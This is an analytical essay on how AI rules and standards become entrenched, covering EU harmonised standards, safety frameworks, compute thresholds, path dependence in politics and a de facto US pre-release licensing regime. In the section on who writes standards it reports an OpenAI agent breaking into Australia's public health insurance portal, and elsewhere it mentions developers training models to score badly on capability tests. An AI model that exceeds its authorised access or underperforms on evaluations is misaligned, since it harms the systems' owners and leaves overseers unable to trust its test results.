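Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, authorities must presume that a system which follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A company may use another method, but it must then prove that the method satisfies the law.

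Following the standard therefore remains voluntary, but losing the presumption is part of the switching cost. Suppose researchers invent a better test for bias the year after the Commission cites a standard on bias. A company that replaces the old test with the new one, rather than running both, no longer follows the standard on that point and loses the presumption until the committee has revised the standard and the Commission has cited the revision. Switching before then is worthwhile only if the new test's advantage outweighs the value of the presumption, so companies may wait years to adopt better tests.

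By early December 2026 the system had produced one standard of this kind. EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise the quality management that Article 17 of the Act requires, including documentation and control of an AI system over its lifetime. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it. That was more than three years after the first request. The standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, and providers still have no cited standard for the accuracy or security of the AI system itself, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declared that EN 18286 "changes everything".

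CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, both entered the Enquiry stage in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard is forecast for publication on 12 January 2027. If the Commission takes about three months over it, as it did with EN 18286, citation would come in April 2027 at the earliest. An amendment reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has delayed the start of the high-risk duties.

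To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the Formal Vote for late AI standards that pass the Enquiry, a change that bears directly on lock-in. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. It says Enquiry comments will be dealt with in the next version, which JTC 21 is to start work on as soon as the first is out. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure, which also moved some drafting to a smaller group, could undermine consensus.

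The first version of a standard can acquire legal force before known objections to it have been answered. If a second version follows quickly, the standards body can consider those objections sooner, but early adopters pay to adapt twice. If the second version takes another three years, companies and auditors will have built their procedures around the first and will have a reason to resist the changes.

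### Certificates, contracts and courts

Companies can also pay an outside auditor to certify that they follow a standard. The main example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including how it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects failures. The auditor does not have to test how well any model performs. Such certificates normally last three years, with a yearly check, so a certified company has staff, records and an audit contract that follow the standard's structure.

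Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001 but were adopting few other international AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish guidance that serves much the same purpose. Roberts and Ziosi also found no public data on who adopts which standard, so anyone who calls ISO/IEC 42001 entrenched is relying on anecdotes. The standard also brings no presumption of conformity in Europe, where EN 18286 fills that legal role, though a company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse many of its records.

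Large buyers can make a voluntary certificate hard to avoid. In some industries a few dominant retailers require one from every supplier, and the suppliers change their behaviour. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because so many industries use the same models that no single group of buyers has much power over the developers. Governments are a partial exception, since they buy on a large scale and can put a standard into every contract. World trade rules push governments towards international standards when they write technical regulations, but allow wide exceptions.

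Courts can entrench a standard without any legislator deciding that they should. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone describes an American example in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. Federal law forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be or how an employer should justify a test. Federal agencies filled in those details in 1978 with guidelines for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests. Under their best-known rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is below four fifths of the highest group's. Nearly half a century later, employers who screen applicants with machine learning still work under those guidelines because neither Congress nor the agencies have written anything to fit the new tools, even though replacing the guidelines wouldn't require anyone to scrap equipment.

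Cofone expects courts to start from the developer's own documents when no official specification exists. For example, an agency might use AI to look for benefit fraud, with a document from its supplier stating what rate of false accusations the supplier considers acceptable. If the system later accuses innocent people, that document will be central to deciding whether the agency complied with the law. The first ruling may then make the supplier's rate a benchmark for other suppliers.

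Courts do not have to accept an industry's own standards. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges that sank in a storm, because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Following common practice therefore gives an AI developer a useful but uncertain defence. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering warned investors that it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots.

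### How company safety frameworks became law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote their own versions. These documents, now usually called safety frameworks, describe which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, though no law required it.

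The law now requires some AI developers to have a safety framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts finished in July 2025 and the Commission endorsed, commits companies that accept its safety chapter to write and follow one. Until a harmonised standard exists, they can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, although it does not give them the presumption of conformity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California normally allows 15 days.

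These laws require companies to have a safety framework but leave most of its content to them. Under SB 53 a developer can strengthen or weaken its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework format itself is becoming harder to replace, because regulators on two continents now expect it and companies have hired people to produce it. If safety frameworks turned out to be a poor way of controlling risk, legislators in several places would have to admit it and agree on something else.

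Voluntary commitments do not always become rules in this way. In 2023 the Biden administration collected safety commitments from 15 companies and, according to the White House (2024), built its executive order on them. Apple joined in July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal process of turning the commitments into rules.

A new set of promises replaced it in September 2026. After a lunch at the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as Duball reports. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, give a team enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He also told reporters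 that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

The announcement included no means of enforcement. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the commentator James Görgen (2026) points out that no public authority will receive the audit reports, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg identified the independent committee as each company's own board. Görgen concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. That is accurate for now, but a later president can easily drop a policy that is only a signed page, as happened with Biden's order. The commitment is more likely to last through what companies do because of it. Auditors who win contracts will develop methods, and a court could treat an ignored promise as evidence of carelessness. Duball noticed that the agencies Trump named to deal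 with misuse did not include the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers about their own conduct.

### Compute thresholds as a worked case

A threshold based on training compute looks like the purest kind of official standard, a single number that anybody can copy. Drafters liked it because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model. For an ordinary language model a common approximation is

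C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American one of 10²⁶.

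The two numbers reflect different aims. Biden's figure of 10²⁶ operations was meant for the next generation of models. In October 2023 no publicly known model had used that many, and outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest, at about 2 × 10²⁵. Two months later, European negotiators settled on 10²⁵, low enough to cover the best models already on sale.

The figure that the states copied from Biden's order was also a placeholder. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and used 10²⁶ only until that was done. AGORA, a database of AI policy, now marks the whole order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

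Technical progress erodes a fixed threshold from two directions. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computing, so capable models slip underneath. Suppose an ability takes C₀ operations today and the requirement shrinks by a factor of k each year. It falls below a threshold T after

t = ln(C₀/T) / ln k

years. If k is 3, a reasonable figure for language models in the early 2020s, an ability that now takes ten times the threshold will escape it in about 2.1 years. Europe's number is a tenth of America's, so at that pace it goes on catching a given ability for about two years longer.

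Cheaper computing has the opposite effect, because more developers can afford to train models above the threshold. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second takes about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶, which costs roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost under $25 million after five years. By then the threshold could cover many models that nobody considers advanced and miss some that are. California limits the first problem by reserving most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but powerful models below the threshold are still missed. The thresholds also don't count the computing that a model uses while answering, which can improve its performance considerably.

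The laws differ in how easily somebody can correct the number:

| Rule | Threshold | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can amend it, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The legislature must vote, after yearly recommendations from a state department starting in 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The legislature must vote |
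| Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft | 10²⁶ | Congress would vote, after yearly recommendations from an official |

Europe's training threshold is also the most flexible in other ways. The Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if it is powerful enough, and a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not powerful enough to warrant them. Companies in California cannot make that argument, and officials there can only recommend a new threshold.

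Lock-in is stronger for the use of compute as a measure than for any particular compute threshold, because replacing the measure would take much more work than changing the threshold. A replacement based on what models can do would need agreed tests, people qualified to run them and some protection against developers who deliberately train models to score badly. Until those exist, legislators who dislike the current threshold will probably still use compute.

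### Who should write the standards

The effects described above favor whoever writes a standard first. Cofone argues that companies are now doing so, mostly by default. European standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline, American agencies have not updated their guidance, and providers have to document compliance anyway. Without a published specification, each provider ends up setting the standard its own system has to meet. He blames a shortage of people who understand both engineering and law, underfunded standards bodies, and companies that benefit from keeping requirements loose.

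Cofone offers cases and a mechanism but does not measure how often courts defer to a provider's documents, and he accepts that providers run a risk because a judge may reject what they wrote. His account of what happens without an outside standard is more convincing. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of them with immigrant backgrounds. A published limit on errors might have forced the authority to stop earlier, but none existed. Such a limit might not have been enough, but officials would have had to explain why they were exceeding it.

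Formal committees have problems too. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, concerned the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the range of people who sit on their AI committee, JTC 21. Canadian legislators faced the same difficulty with an AI bill that left its key definitions to later regulations. Critics said they could not judge a law whose main rules had not been written. The bill died in 2025.

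On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for new national and international standards that complement each other, with common measurements and a shared way to report incidents, and argued that the United States should lead. Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) reports that the proposal covered AI systems that improve themselves as well as today's most advanced models. More broadly, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should agree on basic safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn.

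The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was working with the other two companies on an industry body. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration.

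Their model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA is effective because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules. The comparison leaves this out. An AI company that disliked a rule could resign from a voluntary authority. The authority's standards might still become hard to replace if states or courts began to rely on them before any public body had written its own.

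One reason to worry about who writes AI standards is that a company that decides what counts as an incident also decides much of what regulators will learn. Görgen recounts that OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into Australia's public health insurance portal, and told the Australian government on 10 September. Days later, OpenAI published its own protocol for reporting incidents, with a list of past cases that, for whatever reason, omitted this one.

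Roberts and Ziosi instead advise formal standards bodies to concentrate on well-understood problems, which they call the trailing edge, and not to "standardise the frontier". Newer and faster institutions would write the detailed specifications for the leading edge, in partnership with the formal bodies. Their interviewees respected the formal bodies' procedures but doubted that the bodies could keep up with the technology, attract balanced participation or settle questions of value. One joked that some people who make standards see every problem as one for ISO to solve.

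This advice would reduce lock-in, because the details most likely to go out of date would be in documents that are easy to replace. However, it comes from a study of fairness in language models, which the two researchers do not present as a representative case. The faster institutions they have in mind also include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading developers. Unless public institutes do a good share of the detailed work, the plan would put the companies that Cofone is worried about back in charge of writing the details.

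The case for early common standards is strongest where waiting does not keep the choice open. David advised governments to delay commitments and learn, but he had in mind a market that would otherwise stay undecided. In AI, companies write their own rules during the delay and build habits and software around them, much as North American railways built to rival gauges. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) calls international standards crucial for making countries' rules compatible. It recommends the broadest participation for interface and networking standards, where every extra participant adds value.

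Incident reports are a good candidate for early standardisation. Regulators can compare cases across companies and countries only if everyone records the same basic facts, and nobody can later collect a fact that a company never recorded. A common form would also be easy to extend. Tests for dangerous abilities are a worse candidate, because researchers are still finding out which ones work, and a test that carried a presumption of conformity would be hard to retire after developers had learned to pass it.

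## How governance institutions entrench themselves

A developer who dislikes the Model Context Protocol can use another protocol, but one who dislikes the EU's AI Act has to get the law changed or stop selling in Europe. Pierson (2000) used differences like this in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* to argue that politics is unusually prone to increasing returns, and that changing course is harder in politics than in a market.

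### Why politics is prone to increasing returns

Much of what politics produces, from national defence to clean air, benefits people whether or not they contributed, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. Founding a party, lobby or agency therefore takes a large initial effort, and people join only if they expect enough others to join too. This gives an established organisation a long lead over new rivals. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could gain such a lead. A developer has little reason to accept an authority that its competitors ignore, so once most developers belonged to one, the founders of a second would have to persuade them to move together.

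Pierson cites as evidence the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of Americans (0.5% for single-sex groups). She found 58 since the 1830s, of which 40 were founded before 1900. Of these older groups, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. The count leaves out groups that never reached the threshold, so it shows that large organisations last, but not how many new ones become large.

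Politics is full of formal rules, which bind opponents as well as supporters. People adapt to the rules they live under. They train for particular jobs and build relationships with particular officials, which makes the existing arrangement worth more to them than an untried one. The AI Act involves an AI Office inside the Commission, a board of national representatives, supervisory authorities in the member states and private testing bodies. A compliance officer who has learned to deal with all of them would have to start again under a different law. Pierson objects to calling such adaptations sunk costs, because economists use that term for spending that should no longer affect a decision, and these adaptations remain useful for as long as the old rules stay.

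People who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small early advantage can grow. Eventually they may not need to use their authority openly, because opponents expect to lose and stop trying. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), a study of how to design AI institutions, describes a mild version of this entrenchment in international bodies that coordinate AI policy. Such a body, or its member states, decides who else may join and which joint projects to take on.

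Pierson's last reason is that the results of political decisions are hard to judge. A firm's profits usually fall after a bad decision, but voters have no comparable measure of whether a law is working. California's SB 53, for example, is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophes. If none happens in the next five years, supporters can credit the law and opponents can say there was never any danger. When the evidence is this ambiguous, people tend to accept information that fits their existing view and filter out the rest, so beliefs about a policy can become as entrenched as the policy.

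Liebowitz and Margolis relied on competition and foresight to correct bad choices in markets. Pierson thinks such correctives are weaker in politics, because a badly run agency seldom faces a rival that can put it out of business, and officials can't learn much from results they can't measure. He concedes in a footnote that governments, unlike markets, can order everybody to change at once, as Britain's did when it adopted metric units. He expects this to work mainly where switching is easy for each party and the difficulty lies in getting everyone to move together. A compute threshold is roughly such a case, since Congress could override the figure in three state laws with a single statute.

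### Veto points and short horizons

That statute would have to get past several veto points, stages at which some actor can block a change. A federal bill needs a majority in the House, in practice usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, and opponents can then challenge it in court. Pierson explains that people who design institutions add such obstacles on purpose because they expect their rivals to hold power before long and want their work to survive, even if the obstacles constrain them too. Designers may also gain by giving up an option. For example, a king who lets parliament control taxation gives his subjects more reason to build up wealth, because he can no longer seize what they earn.

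A rule can last even when it has no defenders left, because its critics want to change it in opposite directions. A small example, in the style of the political scientist George Tsebelis's work on "veto players", shows how. If a compute threshold is written as its exponent, the American one is 26. Suppose two chambers must both agree to any change, and each prefers figures closer to its own ideal. If their ideals are 25 and 27, any move away from 26 makes one of them worse off, so the threshold stays at 26 though neither chamber wants it. If their ideals are 25 and 25.5, the first chamber prefers anything between 24 and 26 to the present figure, and the second prefers anything between 25 and 26, so they can agree on any figure between 25 and 26.

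Republican legislators ran into veto points in 2025 when they tried to stop states from regulating AI. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky et al., 2025) describes their failed attempts to attach a moratorium to must-pass bills. The Senate removed it from one of these by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to act against state AI laws. An executive order avoids most of the veto points that a bill faces, but this also makes it easier to undo. Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed testing and reporting duties on developers (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*), lasted less than fifteen months.

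Some veto points are not written into any constitution. Trump's AI order of June 2026 followed weeks of conflict inside the White House, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing before a model's release. The White House scrapped it in May, and the order Trump signed asks companies to submit models voluntarily.

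Politicians' short time horizons add to the inertia. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of the public pension system, Social Security. Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. AI rule reforms could easily meet the same response. If replacing compute thresholds with tests of what models can do took 10 units of money and effort over two years, and then saved 2 units a year for twenty years, the savings would be four times the initial outlay. But a legislator facing an election in two years would see none of those savings before the vote. Pierson contrasts this with markets, where investors can profit today from backing a firm that will do well later.

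European legislators may have shown the same preference in 2026 when they postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which would have cost companies money at once and helped the public gradually. They also had a practical reason to delay, because most of the harmonised standards weren't ready.

### How long policies last

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how persistent laws are by tracing more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. He kept to votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%, because popular laws are more likely both to pass and to last. A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote is much like one that won 49.5%, except that it became law, so any later difference between proposals that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed probably comes from the result of the vote. Economists call this method a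 regression discontinuity design.

A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed proposals passed on a later attempt, mostly within the first few decades.

The gap between the two groups starts at 100 percentage points. Freitas-Groff estimates that it halves in about 50 years, but it is still about 40 points after a century, so its decline slows from roughly 1.4% a year in the first half-century to less than 0.5% a year in the second. He estimates that passing a policy keeps it in place for at least 100 extra years on average, while charities that fund policy campaigns typically assume about five. Part of his estimate depends on extrapolating beyond the century that the data cover.

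The results support Pierson's view of how long policies last, but not his explanation for it. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds after a policy took effect, or that policies built up their own support over time, as increasing returns would predict. Fading attention fits his data best. A question reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and afterwards most people stop thinking about it. An ordinary law can apparently last for decades through neglect, even without a lobby to defend it, though Pierson's mechanisms may still matter for agencies and large programmes, where more people have jobs and money at stake.

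Freitas-Groff found similar results for important and unimportant laws, whether he judged importance by his own ratings or by official forecasts of a measure's cost. He also found similar patterns across policy topics, and in smaller samples of state legislation, acts of Congress and foreign referendums.

Some features of AI rules should make them less durable than the laws in Freitas-Groff's sample. He found signs of less persistence where legislators can bargain over the details, because a failed proposal often returns in a weaker form. For example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Policies that attracted more interest after the vote also proved less persistent, and public interest in AI is still growing. If this carries over, technical definitions that few people read are more secure than the headline duties in AI laws. The 10²⁶ threshold,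 which outlived the order that introduced it, is consistent with that. Freitas-Groff also cites a study finding that presidents repeal executive orders even less often, so the repeal of Biden's AI order seems to be an exception.

A rule can also stay in force after it has stopped doing anything useful. Freitas-Groff thinks a policy's effects may depend more on whether technology makes it obsolete than on whether politicians repeal it. Compute thresholds could easily still be law in 2060 after they have become irrelevant.

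### What a new AI body can become

Stix took Pierson's argument to institutions that governments had not yet built. She reasoned that when something unexpected happens, officials use the bodies they already have, because founding a new one takes longer. The first AI bodies will therefore "constrain or catalyse" whatever governments try later. She examined three early choices:

- Purpose. A body might coordinate other people's efforts, analyse developments, write rules or investigate whether companies follow them. An investigator with a legal right to internal documents can find out far more than one that depends on what companies choose to hand over.
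- Geography. A body with many member countries takes longer to reach agreement, while one with a few like-minded members mostly amplifies their views.
- Capacity. This covers staff, computing power and places to run tests. Officials who can't check a technical claim have to rely on the companies, which lets the companies influence the rules.

Trump's order of June 2026 illustrates all three. It created a secret testing process that measures only how well a model can attack or defend computer systems, and it let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models count as advanced. The participants are American officials and the developers who volunteer. If officials later want to check models for biological dangers, they will have a process designed to test hacking and run by the NSA. They could extend it or start again elsewhere, but extending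 it would be quicker.

Stix supports her claim with reasoning and examples but does not test it, and later events only partly support it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States gave its own institute a new name and mission four months later. Governments can evidently change a young institution's purpose quickly. Technical staff and testing methods take longer to build, so choices about capacity may last longer than choices about purpose.

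### One international body or many

Early design matters more for international bodies because changing them usually requires the consent of several governments. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of treaties to ask whether AI should have one main international institution or many smaller ones.

A central institution can keep policies consistent. Without one, treaties may work against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 encouraged industry to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment. The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, has enough authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A single institution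 is also cheaper to take part in for small countries and campaign groups, which can't send people to dozens of meetings.

Central institutions take a long time to create. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years and then waited another eight for it to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. That comparison exaggerates the effect of adding parties, since the later talks also covered services and intellectual property. Still, a technology that changes every few months could easily develop faster than negotiations like these, and companies or leading states would set the rules by their own conduct while the talks went on.

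A central institution can also be brittle. The features that make it stable may stop it from adapting, and lobbyists have only one body to target. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty reforming its membership and rule-making in the 1990s, as an example of path dependence. They worry that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because a prominent failure in AI governance would discredit better proposals and an ineffective body that survived might block them.

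Fragmentation also favours those who are already powerful. A government that dislikes how one forum handles a question can take it to another, and the United States has done this most successfully. Rich countries moved the debate on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, despite poorer countries' protests. Weaker parties sometimes succeed at this too. Campaigners frustrated by slow arms-control talks helped create a separate treaty banning landmines.

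Path dependence can occur even when there are many institutions, because negotiators copy from one treaty to the next. The method of setting targets with deadlines spread from a European air-pollution convention to the Montreal Protocol and then to the Kyoto Protocol. Countries still use it in their pledges under the Paris Agreement. If AI negotiators borrow in the same way, the first agreement to win wide support could matter more as a template for later agreements than for its own requirements.

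Cihon and colleagues recommend designs that force a review, such as sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless members renew it, and modules that members can add one at a time. Until someone proposes a good central body, they recommend monitoring whether the existing ones conflict, coordinate and fill gaps. Coordination since then has been mixed. The Global Partnership on AI grew out of a Canadian and French proposal that the United States had blocked at the G7. It joined forces with the OECD in 2024, which reduced duplication, but the UN and the Council of Europe have started separate initiatives with different members.

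### A licensing system without a licensing law

In the summer of 2026 the United States acquired something close to a licensing system for advanced AI, without Congress passing a law to create one. Trump's order of 2 June responded to models with exceptional hacking ability, such as Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose who got it early. The order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

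An analysis in Just Security explained that the president could not lawfully have gone further on the order alone. Compulsory permits would need a basis in a new or existing law, and the order invoked none. On 12 June the Commerce Department instead applied export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic's models became unavailable to the public and returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, said the chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5 might preview how regulation would work.

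OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, states that by mid-July officials were dictating which organisations got early access to new models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

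That denial may be correct in law, since no developer needs a permit. But every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic, so a request from the government carried an implied threat. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this argument from the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the right. The post's writer had predicted this when Trump signed the order. Such a practice grows through expectations. After a few releases, companies plan for a review and officials expect them to ask for one, whatever the order allows.

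The order also gave the practice permanent institutions. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture", including the NSA's classified tests. Officials launched a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in July. They completed the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Democrats were still demanding answers in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). A week later, Conner could not determine in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

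Secrecy combines two of Pierson's mechanisms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the framework's rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. Companies that know the rules can prepare for them and have little reason to want them changed, while those that don't know them can't show that the rules put them at a disadvantage.

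The system is not locked in yet, because it is only a few months old and rests on an order that a later president could revoke. Its critics might make it more durable. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a public process in which the president could restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. That would end the secrecy and limit abuse, but it would also make pre-release control harder to undo, because repealing a statute means getting past many veto points. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues for letting standards emerge from industry instead, which it considers far less likely than licensing to "calcify into a competitive moat". But industry standards can also become hard to change once courts and auditors rely on them.

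### Rules made elsewhere

Foreign users who lost Fable 5 in June had no vote in the United States and no way to challenge the decision there. Rules also cross borders less abruptly. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which companies apply European rules worldwide although no foreign law requires it. She gives five conditions:

- The European market is too large for companies to abandon.
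- European regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
- The EU is willing to make its rules stricter than those of other countries.
- The rules cover something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. Investors, by contrast, can take their capital elsewhere.
- Making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe.

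Foreign legislatures sometimes then copy the rules, often because companies that already comply want their local competitors to face the same costs. Bradford calls this copying the de jure Brussels effect, and the change in companies' own conduct the de facto Brussels effect.

The last condition holds for some AI rules but not others. Training a large model twice is extremely expensive, so a European rule about how developers train or test a model should affect users everywhere. A rule about an app feature can affect only users in Europe, because a company can switch the feature off there. In a 2022 study of the draft AI Act, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of it to have a de facto effect, especially for high-risk systems from large American companies.

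The evidence that EU AI rules spread abroad is mixed so far, though the EU's categories seem to have spread further than its specific requirements. Most leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice, and the safety work it requires covers models they sell worldwide. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI much like the EU's high-risk one. But Meta refused to sign the code, and in 2024 it withheld some of its models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. South Korea set its compute threshold at the American figure, not the European one. The safety frameworks that the code requires began as policies at Californian companies, so the EU was adopting their practice. The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties that were supposed to have the strongest effect.

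Countries that don't help draft such rules worry about depending on them, whoever writes them. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* calls this "governance dependency". It reports that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. It also cites research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African conditions, because languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ. For example, a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in English may not refuse them in Hausa.

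African governments' own priorities partly explain this absence. The essay examined 35 speeches and statements and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. All the strategies heavily emphasized development, and almost none of the material discussed long-term risks such as concentrated power or technological dependence at length. The essay covers only what governments say in public, so it can't show how much influence they would have if they tried to use it. Attending more meetings would also be expensive while AI governance remains split among many bodies. Stix adds that a country may feel forced to join an institution that doesn't suit it because it would otherwise be a complete outsider.

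Borrowing rules saves a country with few specialists the cost of drafting its own, and can make it easier to sell abroad. African users may also get protections that their own governments could not have obtained from a large foreign company. How dependent a country becomes is determined by how it adopts the rules. Kenya modelled its 2019 data protection law largely on the EU's, but its parliament can amend that law at any time. No African parliament can amend the EU's code of practice or the American framework, and only a small circle of people can read the American framework.

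## How settled rules and standards are reopened

Repeal and amendment are only the most visible ways of changing a rule. The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, described four gradual routes:

- Replacement, which they call displacement. New rules take the place of old ones, or the old ones simply go, as when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order.
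- Layering. Legislators leave the old rule alone and add new ones on top of it or beside it. Governments that couldn't abolish a public pension, for example, have set up tax-favoured private accounts next to it, and better-off people have come to depend less on the public scheme.
- Conversion. The text stays the same, but officials or courts use it for something new. The Commerce Department did this in June 2026 when it applied export controls to Anthropic's models.
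- Drift. Nobody updates the rule while circumstances change around it. The US federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009 and was still there in 2025, by which time inflation had taken away about a third of its value.

In Mahoney and Thelen's account, the likely route depends on how easily opponents can block a change and how much room the rule leaves for interpretation:

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
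|---|---|---|
| Opponents can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
| Opponents can't easily block change | Replacement | Conversion |

Reformers who can't repeal a clearly worded rule can still add to it. If enforcement is loose, people who benefit from a rule's neglect need only block updates to it to keep benefiting.

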